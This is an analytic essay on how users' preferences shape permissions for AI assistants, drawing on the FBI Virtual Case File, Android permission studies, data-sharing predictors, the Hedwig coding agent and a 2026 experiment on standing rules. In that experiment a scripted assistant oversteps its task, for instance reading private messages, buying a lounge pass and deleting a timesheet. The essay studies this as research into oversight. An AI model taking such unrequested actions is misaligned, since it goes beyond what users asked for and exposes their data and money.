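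Even a client with perfectly settled preferences would run into both problems. The owner of the sorting machine may always have cared about speed and accuracy without realising that more of one would mean less of the other. The software engineer Barry Boehm described something closer to a constructed preference. When analysts asked people what they wanted a program's screens to look like, they usually answered that they couldn't say, but would know it when they saw it. Boehm recommended showing them a prototype, a rough working version, early on. Their answer is ambiguous, though. "I'll know it" suggests that they already have a preference and will recognise it, but someone who forms a preference on seeing the screen could say the same thing.

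### The FBI's Virtual Case File

The FBI wanted its Virtual Case File to replace paper files and an obsolete database with electronic case records. It abandoned the project in March 2005. The main official account is an audit by the US Department of Justice's Office of the Inspector General, *Management of the Trilogy Information Technology Modernization Project* (2005).

In June 2001, the FBI hired the contractor SAIC to give agents a web interface to five existing programs. After the attacks of 11 September, the FBI decided that this would not be enough and asked for a new system. The discovery that Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, had spied for Russia led to tighter security requirements. One project manager estimated that the scope of the wider modernisation programme, Trilogy, grew by about 80%. The expected cost of the software rose from $119.2 million to $170 million.

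Events caused those changes, and better interviews in the summer of 2001 would not have prevented them. Later changes came from the users. Harry Goldstein (2005) reconstructed the project for *IEEE Spectrum*. FBI agents and SAIC engineers spent six months of 2002 in workshops, and in November the two organisations agreed on more than 800 pages of requirements. Over the next year, SAIC showed the agents pieces of working software and received about 400 change requests. When about a quarter of the system was complete, the FBI asked for every screen to show the path the user had taken to reach it, and all eight programming teams had to go back and add this. An SAIC manager recalled agents looking at the software and saying, "That isn't what I meant." Route Fifty (2005) reported that another SAIC executive complained to a Senate subcommittee about the agents' "we'll-know-it-when-we-see-it approach".

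SAIC had an obvious interest in blaming its client, so a ruling by the government office that managed the contract is better evidence. *Federal Bureau of Investigation's Implementation of Virtual Case File* (2005), a report by the House Appropriations Committee's investigators, describes the ruling. The FBI rejected the first version, delivered in December 2003, and listed 17 deficiencies. SAIC replied that some of these were new requests. The office split the list into 65 issues and ruled that 20 were changes to the requirements and 45 were faults in the system. (Goldstein counts 19 changes among 59 issues, almost the same share.) SAIC then estimated that finishing the first version would cost another $56.5 million, of which $4.7 million was for changes.

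By these measures, changes to the requirements made up about 31% of the disputed issues and 8% of the remaining bill. Both figures are rough. The office that made the ruling was acting for the FBI, and it counted a missing search function the same as a box labelled "State" that should have read "State/Province/Territory". The bill also excludes the cost of any earlier changes.

Contracting and management explain much of the rest. Of the eight causes that the DOJ Office of the Inspector General lists, only the first, "poorly defined and slowly evolving design requirements", is about what the FBI wanted. The contract paid SAIC's costs plus a fee, with no firm milestones and no penalties for missing them. Fifteen people held key management posts on Trilogy in little more than three years. Outside engineers found 37 basic design flaws. One of them, which had nothing to do with agents changing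 their minds about screens, was a backup server placed directly below the main one, where a single spilled can of soda could destroy both.

Bad management also made ordinary changes of mind more expensive. The FBI refused to write down what the software had to do to be accepted, and an official told the House investigators that the FBI's attitude was "I'll know it when I see it". That is a reasonable way to judge a sketch, but it is ruinous for a finished system that has taken two years to build. The 800 pages didn't help much either. According to a former SAIC engineer Goldstein interviewed, they specified buttons, colours and logos before anyone had worked out what the system should do.

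The inspector general recommended freezing the critical requirements before signing another contract. The FBI had already tried something similar on a small scale. In 2004 it asked SAIC for only one part of the system, the electronic approval of documents. The two sides rechecked the requirements, set milestones and changed little along the way, and SAIC delivered everything it had promised. About 250 people then tried the software in a pilot that cost about $17 million. The House investigators report that around 70% of them saw more deficiencies than benefits. According to Goldstein, one reason was that the FBI still kept official records on paper, so agents had to fill in each form electronically and then print it, get it signed and file it.

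The pilot was only a fragment of the planned system, and the FBI ran it partly to learn. Still, although freezing the requirements fixed the contractor's problem, most users did not find the pilot worthwhile.

### Specifying first or building a prototype first

For *Prototyping Versus Specifying* (1984), Boehm, Terence Gray and Thomas Seewaldt had seven teams at the University of California, Los Angeles, build versions of the same small program, each 2,000 to 4,000 lines long. Four teams wrote a specification first and three began with a prototype. The finished programs performed about equally well. The prototyping teams wrote about 40% less code, spent 45% less effort and produced programs that were easier to learn and use. The specifying teams' programs scored somewhat better on functionality and robustness, had more coherent designs and were easier to combine with other software.

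The study compared only three teams with four, so one unusually good programmer could account for much of the difference, and a study this small can't show what would happen on a project like the FBI's. But the pattern makes sense, because people trying out a prototype notice a confusing screen at once. They are much less likely to notice that the program will fail when two people edit the same record, since that probably won't happen during a demonstration. Showing a principal an agent's typical behaviour would have the same weakness, because she would see a normal week and not the rare case her rule was for.

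According to Mathiassen, Seewaldt and Stage (1995), most later writers accepted the experiment's main conclusion and recommended using both methods, but few explained how to combine them. Berry and Wing (1984) suggested that both methods work because people who start with either a specification or a prototype are thinking carefully about the problem for the second time when they build the real product. If so, the traveller going to Lisbon could improve her $400 limit without any software, by applying it to her last ten trips and rewriting it where she dislikes the result.

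### Do requirements exist before the product?

According to Ralph (2013), in *The Illusion of Requirements in Software Development*, many projects have few real requirements or none. He defines a requirement as a feature that a product must have to achieve a goal. Suppose *n* different products would all achieve the goal, and write F₁ for the set of features of the first product, F₂ for those of the second, and so on. The requirements R are the features that all of them share:

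R = F₁ ∩ F₂ ∩ … ∩ Fₙ

If the products have nothing in common, R is empty and the goal has no requirements. A company that wants its employees to work fewer hours could buy them better tools or hire more staff, so neither is necessary. Even when the known products share a feature, someone may later think of a product that lacks it. Ralph imagines a company that writes a detailed specification for antivirus software to protect its network. Then someone asks why it doesn't switch to an operating system that has fewer problems with viruses. None of the "requirements" in the document were necessary, because each was a feature of one solution.

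Ralph admits that this is a simplification. A feature may make success more likely without being strictly necessary, and one well-informed remark ("the board will never approve this if it won't work on an iPhone") can be enough to establish a requirement. His definition also leaves out things that people want but don't need, which limits what we can learn about preferences from his argument. The company may have firmly wanted antivirus software for years, even though it had another way to protect itself. Ralph has shown that clients often mistake a means for a necessity, but not that they had no preference until they saw the product.

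The mistake still matters for permissions. Our traveller may tell her assistant "direct flights only" when her goal is to arrive rested. An assistant that treats the instruction as a requirement won't suggest flying a day earlier with a stop, which might leave her better rested for less money. If it knew the goal, it could offer her both. It shouldn't book the earlier flight without asking her, since she may have other, unstated reasons for flying direct.

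Later work takes the scepticism further. *The Dangerous Dogmas of Software Engineering* (2018) argues that most so-called requirements are design decisions. In *Requirements Framing Affects Design Creativity*, Mohanani, Turhan and Ralph (2019) make a psychological claim that Ralph's definition left open, that people in interviews rarely retrieve a lasting preference from memory and instead construct a fleeting one with the analyst. They take this claim from earlier research on preferences and don't test it themselves.

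On the rival view, clients do know what they want, but the information gets lost on its way to the programmers. Supporters of this view can point to NaPiRE, a family of international surveys covering problems in requirements engineering, their causes and their effects. Daniel Méndez Fernández and Stefan Wagner started it in 2012 because the field lacked general evidence about what happens in practice (*Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering*, 2016). Of the 74 organisations that answered in Brazil, 31 (42%) named incomplete or hidden requirements as a problem, and the same number named requirements that were too abstract (*Supporting Defect Causal Analysis in Practice with Cross-Company Data*, 2017). Later analysis again put incomplete requirements and poor communication among the most critical problems (*Towards Guidelines for Preventing Critical Requirements Engineering Problems*, 2016).

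These surveys show that gaps in specifications are common, but they can't settle the dispute. A programmer can't tell whether the client forgot to mention a want or formed it only recently, because either way it is missing from the document. Anyone who calls such a want "hidden" is assuming that the client already had it and forgot to mention it.

The Virtual Case File probably involved both. Staff who deal with foreign addresses would surely have asked for "State/Province/Territory" if anyone had shown them the box in 2002, and people say "That isn't what I meant" when someone has misunderstood them. The request to show the user's path through the system is more likely to have been a new want, since it came after people had seen the screens. Showing similar users different prototypes first would be a more direct test. If they still ended up asking for the same final product, it would be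 hard to argue that the prototype had created the preference.

*A Never-Ending Story* (2025) calls a complete set of requirements an illusion, even for good engineers, but argues that people can and must still work on requirements methodically, and compares this work to education. That seems right for most software, where clients start with a firm idea of some of what they want and learn more as they go.

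### Calling an idea a requirement

Mohanani and colleagues changed how the principal's wishes were presented to the people doing the work, whereas the experiments on defaults and question order changed how someone asked the principal. They gave students with some experience of software development a list of 25 possible features for a health and fitness app and an hour to design the app on paper. Some students read a list of "ideas", such as "The system might measure calorie intake". Others read the same list as "requirements", with "shall" in place of "might". In a second experiment, the requirements were also listed in order of priority. Judges who didn't know which list a student had received scored each design from 1 to 5.

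| Experiment | What the list was called | Average originality | Average practicality |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 42 students | Ideas | 3.43 | 2.52 |
| UK, 42 students | Requirements | 2.67 | 3.48 |
| Finland, 34 students | Ideas | 3.06 | 1.94 |
| Finland, 34 students | Prioritised requirements | 2.06 | 3.12 |

Changing one word moved the scores by about a point on a five-point scale. Mohanani and colleagues suspect that the word "requirement" makes designers fixate on the list and stop questioning it, but their data only partly support this. A simpler possible explanation is that the students were following instructions, since "might" lets a designer depart from the list and "shall" doesn't. The samples were small, and expert designers may be more suspicious of any list than students are.

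A principal who writes a passing preference as a firm rule will probably get an agent that follows it closely and stops looking for alternatives. That may be a loss when the rule is about a hotel or a website, but a rule like "never share my passport number" is meant to be followed that way. Mohanani and colleagues suggest recording how important each item is and how much evidence supports it. The traveller could do something similar by marking the passport rule as fixed and the $400 limit as a first guess.

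### Describing software to an AI

AI coding tools can often turn a written description into a working program within minutes, so the first attempt can serve as a prototype. In *Vibe Coding* (2025), Advait Sarkar and Ian Drosos analysed more than eight hours of video of programmers using these tools while thinking aloud. The programmers described a goal, tried out the result, and then asked for changes or edited the code by hand. Their instructions mixed vague aims with precise technical detail. This fits Boehm's observation, but the programmers could see what they had asked for much sooner. However, people who film themselves programming are probably keener and more skilled than most, and the study didn't compare them with anyone who wrote a full specification first.

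*What Prompts Don't Say* (2025), by Chenyang Yang and colleagues, studies the requirements that developers leave out of prompts, the written instructions they give to the language models inside their products. The models met about 41% of these unstated requirements, but incomplete prompts were about twice as likely to produce worse results after a change of model or wording. Adding the missing requirements didn't reliably help, partly because the models struggled to follow so many instructions at once. The 41% figure is a useful measure of learned intent, but it covers only wants that someone could already state, because researchers need a list of right answers to score a model's guesses.

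A prompt of ordinary length can't specify a whole program. *The Next Turn of the Spiral*, an essay on AI programming, applies the cyberneticist Ross Ashby's principle that a system must be at least as complex as any system it regulates. Two sentences can't determine every detail of a program with thousands of lines. The AI tool fills in the remaining details, and the user discovers them by using the program, if at all.

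### Actions that can't be tried first

A prototype is useful because a client who rejects it loses little. If a traveller asks her assistant for an itinerary and dislikes it, she has lost a minute and learned something about what she wants. But if the assistant emails her colleagues to say that she will miss the first day of the conference because she is exhausted, she may realise only on reading the sent message that she didn't want her manager to know why. She learns as much about what she wants as she did from the itinerary, but too late to keep the reason private.

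The assistant could show her the draft first, as coding agents do when they ask before running a command. It could also list the files it plans to delete, or try the deletion on a copy of the folder. These previews give her something concrete to react to, which is much better than asking her in the abstract whether it may send email or delete files. But a preview shows only the action, not how her manager will reply or that a colleague will need one of those files in March. The FBI pilot revealed the duplicated paperwork only because people used the software for real work, with the old system still running beside it.

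The FBI originally planned for staff to log off the old system on a Friday and log on to the Virtual Case File on Monday, with no way back if it didn't work, Goldstein reports. Outside experts warned against this in 2002 and again in 2004, and the FBI eventually dropped the plan. It planned to deliver its next case management system, Sentinel, in four phases.

An assistant can sometimes create the same margin by choosing an action it can undo, such as moving files to a folder that empties after 30 days or booking a refundable fare. The refundable fare costs more, but it gives the traveller time to find out whether she minds five hours in Madrid. When no reversible option exists, the assistant should have either a firm rule or her approval of the exact message or payment.

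If the assistant acts freely whenever it can undo the result, its estimate of what she wants will be weakest where a mistake is permanent. It will soon collect many corrections about seats, hotels and calendar entries, but far fewer about messages it can't recall and money it can't get back.

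## Phone and agent permissions predicted from past decisions

A user can't take back her location once an app has sent it to an advertiser, so the permission has to be right before the app uses the data. Android phones at first asked for all permissions at installation, and later asked for each one when an app first tried to use the data. Researchers have also built a third design, in which the phone predicts the user's answer from her earlier ones. Others are now trying the same idea on AI agents, which may request many more kinds of data than a phone app does.

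### Everything at installation

Android versions up to 5.1 listed an app's permissions just before installation, and a user who disliked one of them could only refuse the whole app. Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, surveyed 308 Android users online and watched 25 others install apps in a laboratory. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permissions during a given installation. Of the laboratory participants, 42% didn't know permissions existed. Only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered three questions about what particular permissions allow, such as whether an app that can read text messages can also send them.

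The list did help some people. One in five laboratory participants could describe a time when permissions had put them off an app, and Felt and colleagues suggested that this careful minority might protect other users by writing reviews. But even careful readers had to decide before using the app, and the list didn't show when or why the app would use the data.

In *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues gave 36 people modified phones for a week. The phones logged each time an app used sensitive data and sometimes took a screenshot at that moment. In one case, the music app Spotify scanned for nearby wifi networks while the user was playing Solitaire. Looking back at such cases, participants wanted to block over a third of them, and at least 80% of participants wanted to block at least one. Their answers depended on how private they considered the data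 and on whether they could see why the app needed it.

### One answer for every later request

Android 6.0 and Apple's iOS prompt the user the first time an app requests a type of sensitive data, then apply the answer to all the app's later requests for that data. A woman who lets an app use her location to find a restaurant therefore also lets it use her location for advertising.

In *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2017) measured how often people's first answers about a permission matched their later ones. They followed 131 people for an average of 32 days. Up to once a day, participants answered a prompt on their phone about whether they would have allowed something an app had just done, such as reading text messages. They refused 60% of the 4,224 requests, perhaps partly because refusing had no effect on the phone and so never broke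 an app. Permission at installation, which allows everything, matched the typical participant's wishes only 25% of the time. A participant's first answer about an app and a type of data matched the later answers 84% of the time.

That figure combines two different groups. About half the participants (53%) allowed nearly everything or refused nearly everything, and their first answers matched later ones 93% of the time. The other 47% gave more varied answers, which depended partly on whether they could see that the app was running, and their first answers matched later ones only 64% of the time. Asking separately about visible and hidden apps required more questions and did not improve the match.

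As in the living-will studies, some of this agreement would occur by chance. Someone who refuses 95% of requests will repeat her first answer about 90% of the time even if her few exceptions are random (0.95² + 0.05²). For someone who refuses 70%, the figure is 58%, so the 64% in the second group may be only a little better than chance. A first answer works badly for nearly everyone except people who would have been happy with a single rule for all their apps.

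Wijesekera and colleagues then trained a model to predict the answers. One version used the type of data, the time of day, whether the app was visible, and the user's habits, such as how she browsed the web and locked her phone. It was right 84% of the time, no better than repeating the user's first answer. When they replaced the habits with how often the user had refused similar requests, accuracy rose to 92%, though it was only 75% for people who gave varied answers.

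The full design acts on a prediction when the model's confidence is high and otherwise asks the user. Wijesekera and colleagues report that it predicted 96.8% of decisions correctly and made about a quarter as many errors as asking only at first use. To be worthwhile, it also has to reduce how often users are asked, because apps on each phone requested sensitive data about once every six seconds.

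### Learning what an assistant may share

A rule that lets an AI agent send passport details only to recognised airlines would be too strict for a customer of a specialist travel agency and too loose for someone who never wants those details shared. Michael and Roesner (2026) use this example in *How Agents Ask for Permission* to argue that permissions should differ between users. Of the 21 proposals they reviewed for doing this, five predict permissions from the task or its context, and one predicts them from a small set of the user's past decisions.

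Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) make that last proposal in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*. They recruited 205 Americans to train an imaginary personal assistant and kept the answers of 203. Each participant read 20 short scenarios in which the assistant asked to pass data to a tool, such as a social security number to a tax program. For each piece of data, participants chose "always share", "share, but ask me next time", "don't share, but ask me next time" or "never share". The scenarios covered eight areas of life, including entertainment, travel and finance. In five of the 20, the assistant also asked for data it didn't need.

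The predictor draws first on other people's answers. Imagine a table with a row for each person and a column for each request. Most cells are empty, because nobody answered every question. Collaborative filtering, a method common in product recommendations, fills the gaps using people who gave similar answers elsewhere. It represents each person and each request as a list of numbers. It repeatedly averages these lists across people and the requests they answered, so that people with similar answers end up with similar lists. To predict an answer, it multiplies the person's numbers by the request's numbers and adds up the results. Here is an invented example with two numbers in each list, where the person's are 0.8 and 0.2:

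Music history: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

Bank details: 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26

With a cut-off of 0.5, the method predicts that she would share her music history but not her bank details. Wu and colleagues set the real cut-off so that the method wrongly shared and wrongly refused at the same rate.

The predictor then adds the person's own history. A language model receives a prompt with her age range, education, gender, experience with AI and attitude to privacy. The prompt also lists her past decisions, each with the task, the tool, the type of data and her answer. As further examples, it includes only the most reliable collaborative predictions, which cover 35% of requests, because including the rest made the results worse. The language model predicts whether she would share the new item and gives a confidence score, so an assistant could act on the confident predictions and ask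 her about the others. The language model can also handle a type of data that is missing from the table, which collaborative filtering alone can't.

Wu and colleagues tested the predictor by dividing the questions into five parts and predicting the answers in each part from those in the other four.

| Method | Share of requests it decided | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess "share" | 100% | 69% |
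| Predictor without past decisions | 100% | 66.9% |
| Predictor with decisions from one to four past tasks | 100% | 77.7% |
| Predictor with all available past decisions | 100% | 85.1% |
| The same, only when highly confident | 25.9% | 94.4% |
| Collaborative filtering alone, only when highly confident | 27.3% | 95.8% |

Without past decisions, the predictor was less accurate than always guessing "share". It was still safer, because it would have shared about 31% of the items people refused to share, while always guessing "share" would have shared all of them. Adding past decisions from one to four tasks raised accuracy by 10.8 percentage points, though most people would have made more than four decisions in those tasks, since a task could involve several pieces of data.

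The 94.4% figure covers only about a quarter of the requests, so the user would still have to decide the rest. If the predictor decided everything, it would share about 15% of the items that people had said it must never share.

The predictor also did worst on some of the most sensitive data. It was right every time about fitness goals, but only 59% of the time about payment details and 64% about employment details. Most of the mistakes about payment details were refusals to share items that people would have shared. Such a refusal may only delay a booking, whereas the opposite mistake could expose a card number. The predictor also struggled with people whose answers differed a lot between areas of life. It was right only 49% of the time about one participant, who shared freely in travel and health but tended to refuse in finance and shopping.

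### The answers the test left out

The predictor's scores cover only "always share" and "never share" answers. On average, participants chose "always share" 34% of the time and "never share" 11%. The other 55% of answers came with "ask me next time", and Wu and colleagues excluded them from training and testing.

This makes the scoring simpler, because an answer meant for one occasion isn't a clear guide to the next. But an assistant in daily use would receive those requests too, and this predictor can only output "share" or "don't share". It might confidently share a passport scan that its owner was willing to send once but wanted to be asked about every time. Checking for low confidence may catch some of these cases, but the study didn't test this.

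An earlier team of phone researchers similarly excluded cases in which a user refused a permission and later allowed it. Wijesekera and colleagues objected that such reversals are common and reflect what people want, so a model has to account for them. A model should also account for "Ask me next time." It is a preference about who should decide, like the leeway some patients give their relatives, and a predictor could try to learn it as a third possible answer.

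### What consistent answers show

Wu and colleagues found that people's answers were often consistent within one area of life. About 85% of participants either allowed everything or refused everything in entertainment and smart-home tasks, compared with between 32% and 44% in shopping, finance and travel. Different people also often gave similar answers. Among pairs who answered the same requests, about 70% agreed on at least 60% of the data types.

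*PrivacySIM* (2026), which tests how well language models simulate people's privacy choices, describes the same data as highly dependent on context, because a person may share her location with one app and not another. The two descriptions are compatible. For travel tasks, participants chose "always share" 44% of the time for the calendar but 18% for the cloud drive, which held documents such as passport scans. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports that software practitioners also judged the same permission differently depending on its scope, the task and the environment. A person can have firm but different views about passport scans and calendars, and a measure that counts only whether she treated all travel data alike will record her as inconsistent.

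These results count against the strong claim that people have no preference until someone asks. If people made up each answer from nothing, their earlier answers wouldn't help predict later ones, and here they helped considerably. But someone who constructs every answer with the same shortcut, such as "anything to do with money, no", will also be predictable. Participants answered in a single session of about 18 minutes, so the study didn't check whether they would give the same answers a week later. It also kept the same question format throughout, whereas the betting experiments produced reversals by changing the form of the question.

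Participants were sharing imaginary data with an imaginary assistant, so a wrong answer did them no harm and a refusal never delayed a real booking. The researchers first asked them about privacy, hoping to make their answers more realistic, because earlier research had found that such questions make people more cautious. This may have worked, but if a few questions beforehand can change how much people share, then the answers depend partly on how the researchers asked, which is the weak claim.

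A better test would ask people about their real data, on different days and in different formats. But an assistant may only need people's answers to be predictable, even if they make them up when asked, as long as they use the same shortcuts with real data.

Mistakes by the agent also affected the answers. When the agent asked for unnecessary data, 79% of participants chose "never share" at least once, compared with 68% otherwise, and 74% chose "always share" at least once, compared with 83%. The drop in "always share" may come partly from the design, because fewer tasks contained a mistake and so participants had fewer chances to choose it. Fewer chances can't explain the rise in "never share", because they would have lowered that figure too.

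Wu and colleagues conclude that people trust an agent less when it makes mistakes. But their figures compare tasks with and without a mistake, not answers before and after one, so some people may have refused the unnecessary item without trusting the agent less. If trust does fall, a predictor that relies on older answers will share too much just after an error, because the user's preference would have depended all along on the agent being competent. An assistant that has just sent the wrong document should therefore ask more often for a while, even if past answers predict approval.

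### Learning when to ask

*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about how often an agent should check in with its user. Shukla and colleagues surveyed 21 software engineers who use coding agents. Eleven preferred the agent to check in at key milestones, and another two wanted to hear from it only when something risky or unexpected happened. They argue that developers often discover how much oversight they want only after working with an agent for some time, so their coding agent, also called Hedwig, adjusts how often it checks in as it works with a developer.

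Hedwig keeps firm rules separate from learned ones. If a developer writes "never write to files under config/prod/", a program outside the language model blocks every such change. For everything else, Hedwig scores each proposed action on 13 features, including the size of the change, whether it affects security, and how often the developer has refused similar actions. A statistical method called logistic regression turns these features into a number between 0 and 1:

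p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₃x₁₃))

Each x is a feature and each w is the weight that Hedwig gives it. Above 0.90, Hedwig goes ahead and mentions the action only in a summary at the end. Between 0.20 and 0.90, it goes ahead but flags the action for later inspection. Below 0.20, it stops and asks. After each decision, it adjusts the weights. In the standard version of this method, each weight changes by

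η × (y − p) × x

where y is 1 if the developer approved and 0 if she refused, and η is a small number that sets the speed of learning. If Hedwig gave an action a score of 0.8 and she refused it, then y − p is −0.8, so similar actions will score lower next time. An approval would change the weights by only a quarter as much, because the model already expected it.

Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig with two fictional developers, one cautious and one permissive. They gave it invented approvals and refusals for each developer, then had it make 11 changes to a small program for each. Another language model judged that the cautious developer would want to approve four of the changes and the permissive one none. Hedwig asked the cautious developer about all four and two others, and it interrupted the permissive developer four times. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, worked from written instructions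 instead of past decisions. It asked the cautious developer about only two of the four changes, although the instructions covered all four, and it never interrupted the permissive developer.

This was a single run of two small tasks, and Hedwig started with far more examples than a new user would provide. The run shows that the mechanism responds to a developer's history, but not that its responses would suit a real developer.

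Approval is also an unreliable sign that someone doesn't want to be asked. A developer may approve every change to a public interface and still want to see each one first. Another may click "approve" without reading because the requests keep coming, and Hedwig would treat this approval fatigue as growing trust. Hedwig does record how carefully developers review changes, which may help, and developers can withdraw trust from one type of change without losing the rest of their history. But the simplest solution is to ask developers occasionally whether they wanted to be consulted.

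### From one answer to a rule

Suppose a man's assistant asks whether it may forward the details of a family reunion to his cousin, and he agrees. The assistant could conclude that it may send this cousin anything about the reunion, or that it may send family news to anyone who claims to be a relative. Both rules fit his answer, but only the second would let the assistant give the address to a stranger who writes a month later claiming to be his aunt.

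Janus, a system for comparing permission designs, includes an assistant that turns a single decision into a broader rule. In *Janus*, Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) tested six designs in three scenarios, with three kinds of simulated user answering the requests. Yan (2026), who had people write the rules themselves in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, says the Janus results show that a rule suited to one case may not fit a later one. This can happen even when the user's preferences never change, because one answer is compatible with many rules.

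No design in Janus worked best in every setting. Brigham and colleagues found that user input could greatly improve privacy and security, and that AI help could make the decisions less demanding, but they warn that designers have to allow for user fatigue. Simulated users are an easy way to find rules that generalise badly, but they can't show whether a real person would notice a bad rule before approving it.

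More answers from the user would help the assistant choose between rules only if they covered cases where the rules give different results. Ten more requests from the same cousin wouldn't help it decide what to do about the aunt. Before the aunt writes, the assistant could show the user the rule it is considering and a few requests that the rule would allow, including one from a relative he has never met.

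## An experiment on standing rules for a personal AI assistant

An assistant can have its user write a rule instead of guessing one from the user's answers. Yan tested this in August 2026 with 113 Americans who didn't work in software. Each supervised an imaginary AI assistant through the same scripted day, which took about 11 minutes. In 18 actions, the assistant tidied the inbox, got the user to the airport and finished planning a trip. The work required 11 of these actions, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass that nobody had asked for.

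In the approval group, 34 people allowed or denied every action. In the screening group, a language model had already let eight actions through and referred the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones, to the 44 participants. In the rules group, 35 people first set a standing rule for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Each rule was "allow", "ask" or "never", with none preselected. Five harmless actions, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, fell outside the categories and ran automatically.

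| | Approval group | Screening group | Rules group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The rules group let through the most overreach. After adjusting for the order of the actions, Yan estimates that its blocking rate was 20 percentage points below the approval group's, with a plausible range of 8 to 32. This means the rules group let through about 1.4 more unrequested actions per person. In the approval group, 94% of the required actions still went ahead, so people there weren't refusing everything. The figure was 97% in the screening group. Completion was also high in the rules group, where "never" rules stopped only 11 of 385 required actions.

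Rules cut approval requests by about 40%, but the time saved was too small to distinguish from zero. Yan's figures imply that writing the four rules took about half a minute. A user would write them only once, so the time saved should grow over a longer period.

The screening model did better than the people it referred actions to. If the software had blocked everything the model flagged, it would have stopped all seven unrequested actions, but also three required ones, including the ride to the airport. When participants decided, they approved 46% of the unrequested actions.

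### What happened to the 245 unrequested actions

The 35 people in the rules group each faced seven unrequested actions, for a total of 245. "Never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 run automatically. "Ask" rules sent the other 199 to the participants, who approved 133 and denied 66. Participants had therefore personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. Of the 35 participants, 33 approved at least one.

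So many decisions came back to users because 114 of the 140 rules were "ask". Only 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow", and 16 people chose "ask" for all four categories. "Ask" is technically a standing rule, but it only defers the decision to the user.

The firm rules, "allow" and "never", covered 46 unrequested actions and blocked 31 of them (67%). Under "ask", participants blocked 66 of 199 (33%). Participants chose their own rules, so this difference doesn't show that firm rules protect people twice as well. The 67% is just the share of the 46 actions that fell under "never", since "never" blocks every action it covers and "allow" blocks none. Someone who writes "never" for private data would probably have refused those requests if asked. If the people who chose "ask" had been made to pick a firm rule, many might have picked "allow" so that the assistant could get its work done.

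The kind of action also matters. Of the 46 actions, 24 involved private data, and ten of the twelve firm rules for those actions were "never". In the other three categories, firm rules blocked 50% of unrequested actions (11 of 22), while "ask" blocked 34% (52 of 153). This smaller difference is based on only 14 firm rules.

Self-selection of this kind doesn't explain why the rules group as a whole blocked less than the approval group, because the 39.6% figure includes everyone in the rules group, whatever rules they wrote.

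### Why most people chose "ask"

Yan describes the result as a gap between preference and commitment. People may know they want to decide case by case but be unwilling or unable to turn that wish into a rule that decides anything in advance.

We can check this against eight questions that participants answered at the start, two for each category. Each described something an assistant might do, and participants said whether the assistant should do it automatically, ask first or never do it. In the rules group, 53 of the 114 "ask" rules came from people who had answered the two questions in that category differently. For example, a person might want the assistant to pay a small necessary fee without asking but never to buy an optional extra. No single rule for "spend money" can express both preferences, so "ask" was a sensible choice. Another 51 came from people who had said "ask me first"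 both times.

The remaining ten "ask" rules came from people who had given the same firm answer twice but did not make it a rule. They are the clearest examples of people who had a firm preference and would not commit to it. Of the 22 cases of matching firm answers, only half became the corresponding rule. For most of the other "ask" rules, either the form was too coarse or the person had wanted to be asked all along.

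The private-data category is better evidence for Yan's reading, because coarseness explains less there. Both opening questions described access that the user hadn't requested, and both private-data actions during the day involved such access. A "never" rule would have blocked both actions without hindering the task, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". But they didn't know what would happen that day, and a real assistant will sometimes have a good reason to read a message.

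Some experienced users, not just beginners, want to be asked. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 22% of software practitioners said they refuse blanket permissions and prefer to be asked each time.

Yan suggests that a permission form could show examples of actions that the "ask" setting would send back to the user for approval, and estimate how often that would happen. After repeated approvals, an assistant could also propose a narrower rule for the user to confirm, such as allowing messages to one recipient. Confirmation matters because repeated approvals may only reflect fatigue, as with Hedwig.

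### Did people like what they approved?

Users' reluctance to commit explains why so many decisions came back to them, but not why they said yes. Perhaps they liked many of the actions once they saw them. The table shows how often people approved each unrequested action when asked. For the rules group, it covers only the people whose rule was "ask", who numbered between 23 and 31 for each action.

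| Unrequested action | Approval group | Screening group | Rules group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
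| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |

The airport call fits this explanation well. Nearly everyone in every group approved it, and calling a welcome phone call a failure of protection seems odd. It is harder to believe that people were pleased that the assistant permanently deleted an old timesheet, although the timesheet wasn't theirs and they lost nothing by agreeing.

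Some participants did answer differently the second time. In 56 cases, someone in the rules group had answered "never" to a matching question at the start, but their "ask" rule later made the assistant request their approval for the action. They approved 24 of these requests. The approvals could reflect constructed preferences, with an abstract "no" becoming a "yes" when a concrete option appeared. But the wording had also changed. The opening question described private messages "which you didn't ask it to touch", while the later request said only that the assistant wanted to read them. Yan didn't tell participants which actions went beyond the task, so some may have approved a request without noticing that it went beyond what they had asked for.

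Neither explanation accounts for the difference between the groups. People in the approval group couldn't commit to anything in advance either, since every decision came to them, yet they still blocked 60% of the overreach. They also read the same descriptions, so they had the same chance to like them.

Writing rules may have made people feel safer and therefore less careful. Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein, in *Misplaced Confidences*, found something similar when they surveyed 134 students about behaviour such as stealing and taking drugs. Some students could keep an answer out of a research bulletin only by skipping the question. Others had to tick a box before the researchers could publish their answers, and these students revealed more, even though the box gave them an extra chance to refuse. The comparison with Yan's study is speculative, because the rules group didn't report feeling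 reliably more in control than the others.

Haste doesn't seem to explain why the rules group approved more. That group spent about nine seconds on each request and the approval group about eight, though the two groups saw different mixes of actions. Yan accepts that the study can't show the reason for the difference in approvals.

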